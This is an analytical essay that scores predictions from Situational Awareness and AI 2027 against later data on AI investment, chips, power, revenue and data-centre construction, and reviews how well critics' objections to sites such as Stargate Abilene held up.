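Parts of *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* can now be compared with events, and several people have scored them, including the *AI 2027* team. *Europe 2031* came out six months ago, so almost none of it can be tested yet.

### Situational Awareness after one year

The most detailed early audit of Aschenbrenner's essay appeared in June 2025 and used public data up to that month. Aschenbrenner's tables give figures only for every second year, so the auditor filled the gaps by assuming steady growth. On that assumption, the largest training cluster grows about 3.2-fold each year, AI investment, chip output and electricity use double, and AI revenue quadruples. The next table compares the resulting figures with the auditor's evidence.

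| Quantity | Expected in 2025 | Auditor's evidence | Auditor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI investment | $300 billion | About $320 billion planned by four companies | On track |
| AI chips shipped | 15–20 million H100e | 12–16 million chips | On track |
| AI power as a share of US electricity | About 3% | 2.3–2.9% | On track |
| Largest training cluster | 300,000 H100e | 100,000–150,000 chips | Behind |
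| Leading AI revenue run rate | $10 billion early in the year | Microsoft $13 billion in January, OpenAI $10 billion in June | Met at first, then months late |

The auditor estimated that the largest cluster was behind by 0.2 to 0.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5 to 3. But 150,000 chips is half of 300,000, so the evidence supports a factor of 2 to 3, which is 7 to 11 months at the expected growth rate. One reader also pointed out that the auditor had counted Llama 4 among the runs using about 100,000 H100s, when Meta had trained it on only 32,000.

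The gap had narrowed by autumn 2025. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* describes xAI's first Colossus site as having about 200,000 H100s and H200s, 30,000 GB200s and roughly 300 megawatts of power by then. If a GB200 processor counts as 2.5 H100e, like the B200, that is about 275,000 H100e. Aschenbrenner's trend had reached about 400,000 by that point, so the largest cluster was roughly four months behind.

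### Errors in the one-year audit

Some of the auditor's calculations are wrong. One equates 7 to 9 GW with 2.3 to 2.9 per cent of the average US load of 480 GW, but the correct range is 1.5 to 1.9 per cent. The higher percentages correspond to 11 to 14 GW, which is the auditor's total for existing AI data centres plus capacity that companies had contracted for 2025 to 2027. Contracted capacity doesn't use electricity until it opens. The existing AI data centres alone account for 4 to 5 GW, or about 1 per cent of the average US load.

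The verdict on power was still about right, even though the auditor counted American data centres and Aschenbrenner's table covers AI worldwide, using US electricity production only for comparison. Gartner's estimate of 95 TWh for the world's AI servers in 2025, plus 20 per cent for cooling, equals 2.7 per cent of US production, close to the checkpoint of 3 per cent.

The auditor also wrote that AI's share of TSMC's advanced wafers had met its checkpoint of around 15 per cent, but by the auditor's own count AI took 6 to 7 per cent of these wafers in 2025. The result depends heavily on which wafers count as advanced. The auditor included everything made with 7 nm or newer processes. The trend would look very different for 3 nm wafers alone, the newest large group, since SemiAnalysis expected AI to take just under 60 per cent of those in 2026. Aschenbrenner's figure for that year is about 25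 per cent of "leading-edge" production.

A larger error affects algorithmic efficiency. The auditor multiplied the savings from better training methods, model designs and data for a total gain of 3.5- to tenfold since GPT-4, then spread it over 15 months. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 27 months before the audit. Over 27 months, the gain is only 1.7- to 2.8-fold a year, below Aschenbrenner's threefold. Readers also doubted some of the savings, because many new training methods look good in small tests and then fail to spread. Ho and colleagues' later estimate of sixfold a year, which rests on the measured performance of real models, is better evidence that Aschenbrenner wasn't too optimistic.

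The auditor's treatment of gains from better use of finished models is weaker still. The auditor counted a reasoning model's rise from 15.6 to 71 per cent on a maths competition as a 4.5-fold jump, but a ratio of test scores is a poor guide to how much extra computation would have had the same effect.

### The two-year reviews

A review from March 2026 covered more of the essay's claims, but an AI model did most of the work. The reviewer supplied the prompts and framing, had Anthropic's Claude check each claim against web sources, and had Google's Gemini criticise the results in two rounds. The clearest miss was revenue, which was no more than $60 billion, compared with the $100 billion Aschenbrenner forecast for mid-2026. The reviewer softened the wording after a commenter objected that a forecast off by less than a factor of two wasn't so bad. The reviewer also added a section on competition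 between the US and China, a central part of Aschenbrenner's argument, after another commenter pointed out that the review covered it too briefly.

A scorecard published around the essay's second anniversary graded eight predictions. Three were on track: AI's performance on knowledge work, growth in effective compute, and capital spending, which had run ahead of the forecast. The prediction that open-source models would fade was wrong. The best of them were only three to six months behind the leading private models. Of the other four predictions, two were open and two were too early to judge.

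The count slightly overstates Aschenbrenner's accuracy, because the scorecard discusses the revenue shortfall separately and leaves it out of the eight predictions. Including it would make the result three successes and two misses. Readers also disputed the verdict on open-source models, since investors still seem to think that private models have a lasting advantage. The scorecard usefully states in advance what would change each grade. For open-source models, it would be a gap of more than 18 months that lasted for two generations.

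These reviews aren't independent of each other. The scorecard also relied substantially on Claude for research and drafting, and its effective-compute verdict was based on the June 2025 audit, which had the 15-month error. If Claude misreads a claim or misses a source, both reviews could repeat the mistake. A person can catch such errors by checking the original figures, as readers of both reviews began to do.

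*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with evidence up to May 2026 and found a sharp divide in how they had fared. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on course. Aschenbrenner had expected AI developers to let models spend much more computation on each answer, and OpenAI released such a model within months. Electricity also became a major constraint, and companies turned to natural gas. Meta, for example, ordered ten gas plants for its Hyperion site.

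The political forecasts did much worse. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to lead a national AGI project by 2027 or 2028, supported by trillions of dollars from Congress and a coalition of democracies. By Dubach's account, none of this had happened, and the government had loosened its controls on chip exports instead of tightening them. The political claims are also harder to score, because some of the deadlines have not passed and some of the claims were recommendations. For example, Aschenbrenner argued against building AI data centres in the Gulf states. The US later approved large chip sales there, which went against his advice but did not show that a forecast was wrong.

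### How the AI Futures Project grades AI 2027

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check from that autumn, put events about one month behind the scenario. Nearly all the developments that the story placed in August had happened by the end of September. The delay had built up over a period that took four months in the story and five in reality, so progress was running at about 80 per cent of the predicted speed. At that rate, the delay would keep growing, and events set in January 2027 would happen around June.

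The AI Futures Project used the same idea in February 2026, when it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each prediction it estimated a pace multiplier, m, which can be written as

m = time the scenario took to reach the observed value / time reality took to reach it

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and reached $500 billion about six months later, in October. The leading company in the scenario reached $500 billion in June, after less than three months. The project put the real pace of valuation growth at 44 per cent of the scenario's.

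Overall, quantitative progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. To project a later event, divide its distance from the scenario's start by the multiplier:

projected date = start + (scenario date − start) / m

In the story, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, about 21 to 33 months after the start. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in training computation and research staff, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

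The 65 per cent depends on how the grades are averaged. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned compute. A simple average of all the grades is 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. When the project grouped the predictions into categories and weighted each category equally, the average was 58 to 66 per cent. Compute growth was mostly on pace, so the simple average is higher because it gives compute more weight. If the seven compute predictions averaged 95 per cent, for example, the other eight would have to average about 58 per cent to produce the overall mean of 75 per cent.

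The project prefers the category average because its main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute. For an audit of chips and power, the compute grades are more useful on their own. Those grades are good, except possibly the one for the largest training run. The project's best guess was that no company had trained a model with much more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, though developers keep these figures secret.

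A pace multiplier can also confuse an error in the starting level with an error in the growth rate. The lowest grade, 17 per cent, was for how much AI speeds up AI software research. The newsletter Second Thoughts first took this to mean that the speed-up was only 17 per cent as large as predicted. The scenario's writers replied that they had overestimated the speed-up at the start of the story. Their later estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for April, so the scenario's scale showed almost no progress, even though the speed-up had grown at about the expected rate.

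### Two later updates

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. Part of the change came from dropping its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had gone badly, and its compute predictions for late 2025, most of which had gone well. Dropping the benchmark predictions would tend to raise the average and dropping the compute predictions would tend to lower it, so a reader can't tell how much of the increase reflects faster progress.

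The same update lists several misses. There was no sign of the national project that brings China's AI companies together in mid-2026 in the scenario. The leading US developers also hadn't reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by then. The largest error was about public concern over AI, although the project wondered whether it had picked a poor survey to measure it. The scenario was more accurate about China's technical position. China's best models were about seven months behind, compared with six in the scenario, and 12 per cent still seemed a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute.

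Then in November the group reported that one measure was ahead of the scenario. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused around 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4 per cent even under their most aggressive model.

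That result is much less certain than a count of chips. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration on a multiplicative scale (so that a doubling implies an AI contribution of 2^0.8 = 1.7), AI's contribution is between about 1.2 and 2.4. At the bottom of that range, the five-month lead would probably disappear. Lifland and colleagues still brought their forecasts forward because of the estimate, and they now expect AI that outperforms the best human researchers to arrive in 2027.

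### Forecasts and outcomes

The next table puts the main measurable forecasts side by side. A plus sign means that the outcome was higher than the forecast.

| Scenario | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | World AI investment, 2026 | About $500 billion | About $650 billion | +30% |
| | AI chips shipped, 2026 | Tens of millions of H100e | About 30 million | In range |
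| | AI power as a share of US production, 2026 | 5% | About 5% | Close to zero |
| | Largest cluster, mid-2025 | 300,000 H100e | 100,000–150,000 | −50% to −67% |
| | Largest cluster, 2026 | 1 GW | About 1 GW by the end of the year | Close to zero |
| | Leading AI revenue run rate, mid-2026 | $100 billion | About $65 billion | −35% |
| *AI 2027* | World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 16 million operating, 20 million sold | −11% to +11% |
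| | World AI power, end of 2025 | 15 GW | About 25 GW | +67% |
| | Leading company's revenue run rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | +11% |
| | Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 4 months late |
| | Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | −10.5 points |
| | Leading US company's advantage, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months | Shorter |

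SWE-bench Verified is a test in which AI models fix real software problems. The outcomes for 2026 are estimates. The investment figure covers four companies and leaves out a third of Amazon's spending. The chip figure assumes sales grew 2.5-fold from about 12 million H100e in 2025. The power figure is Gartner's estimate for AI servers plus 20 per cent for cooling.

The cluster figure for 2026 comes from the trend in the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) counts only the computing equipment's power, while Aschenbrenner's figure includes cooling, so a site that just reached 1 GW in this ranking would exceed his figure.

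### How often AI scenarios fail

Nobody seems to have systematically surveyed AI scenarios, so there is no reliable failure rate. A survey would have to collect the scenarios published in a given period, including the forgotten ones, and score them all by the same rules.

The nearest thing to a track record for AI scenarios is a record of separate predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed. That is a success rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if partial successes count as half. Because the grading is done in-house and the rate depends on how bold the predictions are, it can't be applied directly to anyone else's forecasts.

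A scenario contains many predictions, so the exact sequence of events it describes will almost never happen. If a scenario contained 15 independent predictions, each with an 80 per cent chance of coming true, the chance of all 15 coming true would be 0.8^15, or 3.5 per cent. Real predictions aren't independent, since a chip shortage would affect many of them together, but the chance would still be low. A failure rate therefore means little unless the scorer says how large an error or how long a delay counts as failure.

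The scenarios that people have scored are also a small and unusual sample. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* are two of the most famous, and a scenario is less likely to stay famous if its early predictions fail quickly. Forecasters can also have successes before they write a famous scenario. *AI 2027* lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed it, and Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Scorecard writers choose which scenario to grade, and concrete predictions are the easiest to include. The two-year scorecard's author acknowledges that this favours numbers over strategic claims.

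The test so far has also covered the easier part of both scenarios. A commenter on Second Thoughts describes *AI 2027* as two stories, one where AI improves steadily until early 2027 and one where it suddenly takes over most office work. Good results in 2025 support the first story but are weak evidence for the second. A constant pace multiplier has the same weakness because it stretches the whole timetable evenly. If AI has to reach a certain level before it can speed up research, a small delay in reaching that level could have a much larger effect on later events.

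### Which quantities were easiest to forecast

The reviews suggest that forecasters did better on the total build-out than on the largest cluster, politics or AI's abilities. The table supports part of this. Investment and chip totals were within about 30 per cent of the forecasts, while the largest cluster was at one point less than half the expected size. But *AI 2027* underestimated total power by 10 GW, mainly because of its estimate of power per chip.

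Totals have a statistical advantage over the largest cluster, because different companies' errors partly cancel out. If four equally large companies each spend 30 per cent more or less than expected, and their errors are independent, the total will typically be off by only 15 per cent. AI companies tend to expand and cut back together, so less will cancel than in this example, but some still will. The largest cluster depends on the plans of one or two companies, so errors don't cancel in the same way.

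Long lead times also make infrastructure easier to forecast, because much of the next two years' capacity is already visible. Dubach notes that readers of chip-industry research and company presentations could have worked out most of Aschenbrenner's infrastructure forecasts. This visibility makes forecasts more reliable over two years but gives little reason to trust the same trend over six years.

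On politics, Dubach argues that scenarios that assign dates to events work well when the underlying process follows a regular trend and badly when it depends on elections, coalitions and changes of leadership. Europe 2031 is a small example, as it placed US restrictions on foreign access to an AI model about three years too late. The explanation is plausible and fits the record so far, but there have been too few political events to establish it firmly.

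Forecasts of AI's abilities have a mixed record. *AI 2027* predicted far more progress on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 than occurred, but Aschenbrenner expected models to master GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, within a generation or two of models. The best score was about 60 per cent when he wrote, and had reached 94 per cent by May 2026.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey in which 421 people forecast the year ahead. The median forecast was almost exact for two of five tests of AI ability and within 13 percentage points for two more. On the fifth, a cybersecurity test, models scored 82 per cent instead of the expected 62. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined revenue run rate of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology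 as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Even from the correct starting point, two- to threefold growth would have given at most $19 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold. Epoch AI suggests that people forecast test scores better partly because they had better data on them. Most respondents came through one AI newsletter and its social media, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so their results may not apply to forecasters in general.

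*AI 2027* depends more on AI's effect on the speed of research than on power capacity, but that effect has been the hardest quantity to score. Its grade went from the worst in February to five months ahead in November, and much of that change came from new estimates of something nobody can observe directly.

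## Retrospective scoring: physical objections that events outpaced or upheld

Since 2024, utility executives, investors and journalists have named data centres that they thought nobody could power, pay for or finish on time. An auditor can score these forecasts in the same way as a scenario's, by recording what each critic said would not exist, by what date and why, and then checking the site.

An objection is easier to score if it includes a date. A critic who says a site won't open before 2027 will be proved right or wrong by then. If the critic says nobody can ever build it, one working site would refute the claim, but no amount of waiting would confirm it.

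### Five-gigawatt sites

In September 2024 OpenAI gave the White House a document on the benefits of building 5 GW data centres. Joe Dominguez, who runs the nuclear plant owner Constellation Energy, had heard that OpenAI wanted five to seven of them. Energy Connects' *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout* quotes him as saying, "I don't believe it's feasible as an engineer". He added that it certainly wasn't possible soon enough to matter for national security. The largest power deals of the time were much smaller. Fortune (2024) describes Microsoft's agreement to buy the output of a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, which would supply 835 megawatts from 2028, about a sixth of what one 5 GW site would need.

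Nobody has a 5 GW data centre yet. The largest AI site is Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*), and the record for computing equipment at one site is about 1 GW. If that record keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach 5 GW around the end of 2028. OpenAI has leased a campus planned for 10 GW (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*), but a lease doesn't show that anyone can power it. Events have therefore upheld Dominguez's doubt about timing for two years, but they haven't yet settled his doubt about feasibility.

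He has since become more optimistic about power in general. Utility Dive reports that he told investors the existing system had significant spare capacity in more than 99 per cent of hours, and called the problem "a peak capacity concern, not an energy concern". Constellation would benefit if data centres connected to existing plants instead of waiting for new ones. Spare capacity across a region doesn't mean that the local lines could deliver 5 GW to one site.

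### The money for Stargate

In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a venture that would invest $100 billion in US data centres and perhaps $500 billion over four years. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, replied that the investors didn't have the money. *Is a Plan for $100 Billion in AI Data Centers* (Yurman, 2025) reports his claim that they had secured less than $10 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the money was available.

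Musk may have been right about how much the investors had secured that week, but his claim has failed as a reason to expect that Stargate would never get built. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost of the first campus, in Abilene, Texas, at $31.2 billion. Oracle owns the chips there and has raised money in stages as construction proceeded. It spent $55.7 billion on data centres in its last financial year and wanted to raise another $40 billion (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). It raised a further $20 billion in November 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

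Oracle now says it has all the funding it needs to fulfil its OpenAI contract. That settles whether Oracle can build the data centres, but OpenAI may not be able to keep paying for them. Oracle doesn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 financial year, and OpenAI's revenue has stalled. The full $500 billion is also unproven, since the four-year period runs until January 2029.

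### The Abilene dispute

The most specific objections came in October 2025 from the technology writer Ed Zitron. In *The AI Bubble's Impossible Promises*, he argued that Abilene would lack the power it needed in mid-2026, would not be ready that year, and would have enough power in 2027 at best. He considered the site's gigawatt substation very unlikely before 2028, and called gigawatt data centres in general "a pipedream" that more than likely nobody would ever build.

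Zitron started from the 550 megawatts of power equipment on the site, made up of a 200-megawatt substation and 350 megawatts of gas turbines. He took Abilene's advertised 1.2 GW to mean computing equipment alone, added 43 per cent for cooling and losses, and concluded that the site needed 1.7 GW. But each of the eight buildings has about 103 megawatts of computing equipment, a figure that also appears in a later post on Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At. That makes 824 megawatts, or about 1.18 GW with Zitron's 43 per cent added. The advertised 1.2 GW therefore covered the whole site, and Zitron counted cooling and losses twice. His main point still held, because 550 megawatts was less than half of what the finished campus would need.

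Epoch AI has tracked what happened next, building by building.

| Date | Buildings operating | Computing equipment (megawatts) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 | Company announcement and satellite image |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 | State building filing |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 | Estimate from images and an Oracle post |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 | Oracle's statement to investors |
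| November 2026 | 8 | 824 | Estimate from the pace of earlier buildings |

Zitron was right about mid-2026, when only half the campus was operating. The developer had planned to finish the last six buildings by then, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Epoch AI was also too optimistic, and its *Changelog* (2026) records that in April it moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November. Even November may have been too early, because on the 20th Oracle still described the campus as "nearly complete". The forecast that Abilene would not be ready in 2026 could therefore still prove correct, though only by a few weeks.

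Power was probably not the only cause of the delay. In March 2026 the on-site power plant looked complete, but Building 6 still had no chillers, the machines that cool its computers. The first two buildings went up in 12 months, faster than any other project the research firm Cleanview had measured. But during the first winter, problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

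The substation forecast was wrong by a wide margin. Zitron's sources told him in October 2025 that the developer had only recently broken ground. By January Epoch AI thought the substation was nearly complete, and in July it looked complete, 17 months before the start of 2028. A finished exterior doesn't prove that the substation is supplying power, but the six buildings that Oracle had delivered by September could draw 618 megawatts, excluding cooling. That is more than the old substation and the turbines could supply together, so the new substation is probably in use.

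Whether anyone has now built a gigawatt data centre depends on which power figure is used. Assuming Zitron's figure for overhead, Abilene's whole-site peak power passes 1 GW when the seventh building opens, but its computing equipment will reach only 824 MW.

Zitron also argued that the finances would fail because old chips lose their rental value. The hourly rent for an H100 fell from $8 in 2023 to $2 in 2024. In the summer of 2026, however, Oracle told analysts that it had renewed or resold every expiring chip contract at a 20 per cent higher price, and that most of those chips were at least four years old, according to Wallstreetcn's account of the call. The increase reflects a shortage, so it is weak evidence of what old chips would earn in a glut.

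### A cancelled expansion

In March 2026 OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, which Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026) puts at 600 megawatts. Nothing physical had stopped the expansion, though the cancellation seemed to support the sceptics. OpenAI moved the capacity to other sites, and Epoch AI (2026) reports that Microsoft then took up an adjacent 900-megawatt site with the same developer, Crusoe.

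Collins (2026), in *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan*, reports that Crusoe had less success in Wyoming, where it paused a large project after failing to win customers, including Google. The pause is evidence of weak demand for that one site. Counting either case as a power shortage would mean scoring the wrong objection.

### The year of delays

In December 2025 David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia, predicted in *AI in 2026* (Cahn, 2025) that 2026 would be the "Year of Delays" for data centres. An average AI data centre takes about two years to build, so many projects announced in 2024 were due to open in 2026. Cahn expected delays because suppliers had not expanded enough. TSMC had increased its revenue by 50 per cent since 2022 but its capital spending by only 10 per cent, and customers couldn't force it to build faster. Generators, cooling units and skilled workers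 might also run short.

Several large projects fell behind, including Abilene and Oracle's New Mexico campus, which still has no power source. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100e at the New Mexico site at the end of 2028, but SemiAnalysis expects the site to get its first power only in 2029. On 10 September Oracle told analysts that construction there was going well. Two weeks later it sent the developer a force majeure notice, a formal claim that events outside a party's control are preventing it from meeting a contract. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, attributes the notice to energy delays. Company statements are therefore weak evidence that a site is on schedule.

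Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reports that the two companies have also started looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to fill the gap while their gigawatt projects lag. It would take 33 to 50 of these sites to supply 1 GW.

Total capacity still grew quickly. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts to customers between June and August 2026, about three times the previous quarter's amount and 73 per cent of its total for the previous financial year. Goldman Sachs expects US additions of all kinds to be 60 per cent higher in 2026 than in 2025, even after allowing for late projects. Cahn's forecast was right about many individual sites, but it would have mattered little to a scenario that needed a given number of gigawatts worldwide.

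The record on Cahn's reasons is also mixed. The TSMC shortage had arrived by March, when 3 nm wafers were scarce, but the worst shortage of electricians is not due until 2027. Cahn usefully suggested checking whether cloud companies start storing new chips in warehouses because they have nowhere to install them. Epoch AI's count of operating chips can't be used to check this because it assumes the same delay between sale and use for every chip.

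Cahn also expected forecasts of AGI to move later, as more people came to believe it would not arrive before the 2030s. Over the year, the AI Futures Project instead moved its forecasts earlier.

### A ceiling of 50 gigawatts

Ehsan (2026) reports in *Big Tech Is Making 'Empty Promises' on 500 Gigawatts of Data Centers* that Jigar Shah, who once ran the US Department of Energy's loan office, claimed in spring 2026 that builders could add at most 50 GW of data centres by 2030. His figure will be easy to score.

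Shah's 50 GW ceiling looks too low. Goldman Sachs expected US builders to add 11.5 GW in the last nine months of 2026. If they then added 13.6 GW a year, the bank's forecast for all of 2026, they would pass 50 GW just before 2030. If they also add the 36 GW that Goldman Sachs forecast for 2027, they will pass it in early 2028. But Shah's broader complaint, that companies have announced far more than they can deliver, could still be right, since 50 GW is only a tenth of the 500 GW announced.

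### Forecasts that had to be raised

Professional forecasts have also been too low. In April 2025 BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, projected about 78 GW of US data-centre demand in 2035. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that the firm raised this to 106 GW in December 2025 and 194 GW in July 2026, about 2.5 times its projection 15 months earlier.

Goldman Sachs expects US data centres to draw an average of 66 GW in 2027. If that is right, they will reach 85 per cent of BloombergNEF's original figure for 2035 eight years early. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of US capacity in 2030 also now looks too low.

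If BloombergNEF's new figure of 194 GW is 20 per cent of US power, the total is 970 GW, twice the country's present average output. The percentage therefore probably refers to peak demand, and comparing the 194 GW with average output would exaggerate the load.

A raised forecast also shows only that the forecaster now expects more data centres, perhaps because developers have applied to build more. Many applications come to nothing, so forecasters who were too low in 2025 could overshoot in 2026. In Texas, requests to connect large new loads grew from 99 GW in February 2025 to over 410 GW in April 2026.

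### The internet and half of US electricity

The best-known forecast of this kind was far too high. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8 per cent of US electricity and that half of the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Mills had made a similar case in a report for a group backed by the coal industry. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, says the coal industry put out a version that gave the date as 2020 and concluded that a strong economy needed far more coal-fired power stations.

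Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tested the starting figure by multiplying the number of computers, printers and network devices by their power use and hours of operation. The total was about 74 TWh a year, or 2 per cent of US electricity. Adding telecoms equipment and electronics manufacturing raised it only to about 3 per cent. The predicted growth didn't happen either. Lovins puts data centres at 4.4 per cent of US electricity in 2023. That figure excludes home and office computers, but no plausible allowance for them would bring the total near half.

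Many people, including senior officials, believed the forecast. Lovins writes that companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants and that investors lost money. The slump that nearly bankrupted the turbine makers followed this overbuilding. Cheap gas and newly deregulated electricity markets also encouraged the building. Most of the new plants burned gas, not the coal that the forecast's backers wanted to sell.

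Lovins argues that AI forecasts are repeating the error and could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars of unnecessary construction. Developers often propose more data centres than they will build, and AI's technical efficiency roughly quadruples each year. US demand for grid electricity had hardly changed when Lovins wrote in May 2025. It fell in 2023 and rose 2 per cent in 2024, while data centres' share went from 4.4 to 4.5 per cent. Lovins also cites a warning from the three main US credit-rating agencies that actual loads may be significantly lower than announced.

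The comparison with 1999 is weaker on current demand. Huber and Mills overstated how much electricity computers were already using, so their projection started too high. Today's estimates of AI's electricity use come from chip sales, power ratings and satellite images, and independent methods give similar totals. Lovins's starting figures are less certain. The paper puts AI's share of data-centre electricity at about a quarter in one passage and at 11 per cent worldwide for 2025 in another. Gartner's estimate for AI servers, with cooling added, is 23 per cent of the IEA's total for 2025, which supports the higher figure.

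The efficiency argument has also done badly so far. AI became far cheaper to run in 2025 and 2026, but customers and developers used so much more of it that total demand kept rising. Goldman Sachs estimates that US data centres drew an average of 31 GW in 2025, about 6 per cent of US electricity. That is above Lovins's 4.5 per cent for 2024, although the two estimates use different methods.

Lovins could still be right about overbuilding, because supply can outgrow even fast-growing demand. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas plants dedicated to US data centres, and another 200 GW of fossil-fuel plants for the grid. Their combined capacity is nearly twice BloombergNEF's raised forecast for all data centres in 2035. But the grid plants will serve other customers too, and developers have begun work at only about a fifth of on-site gas projects.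 If they finished only that share of the 177 GW, about 35 GW would open and there would be no glut.

Lovins proposes that regulators require data-centre developers to guarantee their power payments with bonds or insurance. This would protect households if the demand never came, and would cost developers little if it did.

### Why objections fail and when they hold

| Objection | Made | Time until its date | Result by December 2026 |
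|---|---|---|---|
| Dominguez: 5 GW sites not feasible | September 2024 | No date | Open |
| Musk: Stargate lacks the money | January 2025 | No date | Failed for Abilene, open for the full $500 billion |
| Zitron: Abilene short of power in mid-2026 | October 2025 | 8 months | Held, though power may not have been the main cause |
| Zitron: no gigawatt substation at Abilene before 2028 | October 2025 | 27 months | Failed |
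| Cahn: 2026 a year of delays | December 2025 | 12 months | Held for many sites, but total capacity grew quickly |
| Shah: no more than 50 GW before 2030 | Spring 2026 | About 44 months | Open, likely to fail |

The objections that held concerned dates no more than a year away. Six famous claims, two of them from one writer, are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern is what we would expect from construction lead times. Over a few months, a builder can use only the equipment already on order, but given a few years it can change the design, pay more or find another supplier.

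Yurman's analysis of a 5 GW site shows how a critic can go wrong by assuming a single technology, in this case nuclear power, which would cost $30 billion to $40 billion and take at least a decade. The estimate is reasonable for reactors, and the two most recent ones in Georgia came seven years late. But AI companies didn't wait for reactors: SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft signed deals for over 5 GW of on-site generating capacity in part of 2026 alone, and that Google is installing 930 MW of gas turbines at one campus and 900 MW of fuel cells at another.

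High prices also bring in suppliers that a critic wouldn't have counted. SemiAnalysis counts 12 companies that have each won more than 400 MW of orders for on-site gas power at US data centres. One supplier is Boom Supersonic, a passenger-jet start-up that has agreed to supply Crusoe with 1.2 GW of turbines. Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean had warned against underrating this kind of response. But on-site power often costs much more than grid power, and it has delayed some data centres.

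Other critics see that a project is late and wrongly conclude that it can't be built. At Abilene, operating capacity doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, and roughly doubled again by November if Epoch AI's last estimate is right. At that pace, a campus with half the power it needs is about five months late. Zitron's figures justified forecasting a delay like that, but he concluded that gigawatt sites would probably never exist.

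Objections are strongest when a project depends on one supplier or permit and has no time to replace it. TSMC's customers couldn't get more 3 nm wafers in 2026 at any price, because no other company could make their chips and new factories were more than a year away. Oracle's New Mexico campus likewise depends on one unbuilt gas pipeline. An auditor can test an objection by asking how long the fastest substitute would take. If it would arrive before the scenario's date, the shortage will probably raise costs or move the work elsewhere; otherwise, the shortage will delay the scenario.

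## A systematic procedure, with lessons from energy and climate scenarios

Auditors of AI scenarios have each used their own methods, so their verdicts are hard to compare. Energy researchers have worked on a similar problem for much longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, relies on scenarios from integrated assessment models, which simulate energy, the economy and land use together. These models can produce thousands of ways to cut carbon emissions. Jessica Jewell, who studies energy technology at Chalmers University in Sweden, objects in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Apolitical Climate Futures* that such scenarios let technologies grow as fast as the plan requires.

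### Comparing scenarios with past growth

To find out whether scenarios outpace history, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2012), in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the growth of eight technologies, including oil refineries, nuclear plants, cars and light bulbs:

y = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

Here y is total capacity at time t, K is the level at which growth stops, b is the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint. Capacity takes (ln 81)/b years to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of K. After adjusting K for the size of the energy system, Wilson and colleagues found that each extra decade of growth went with a final size about 4.5 times as large.

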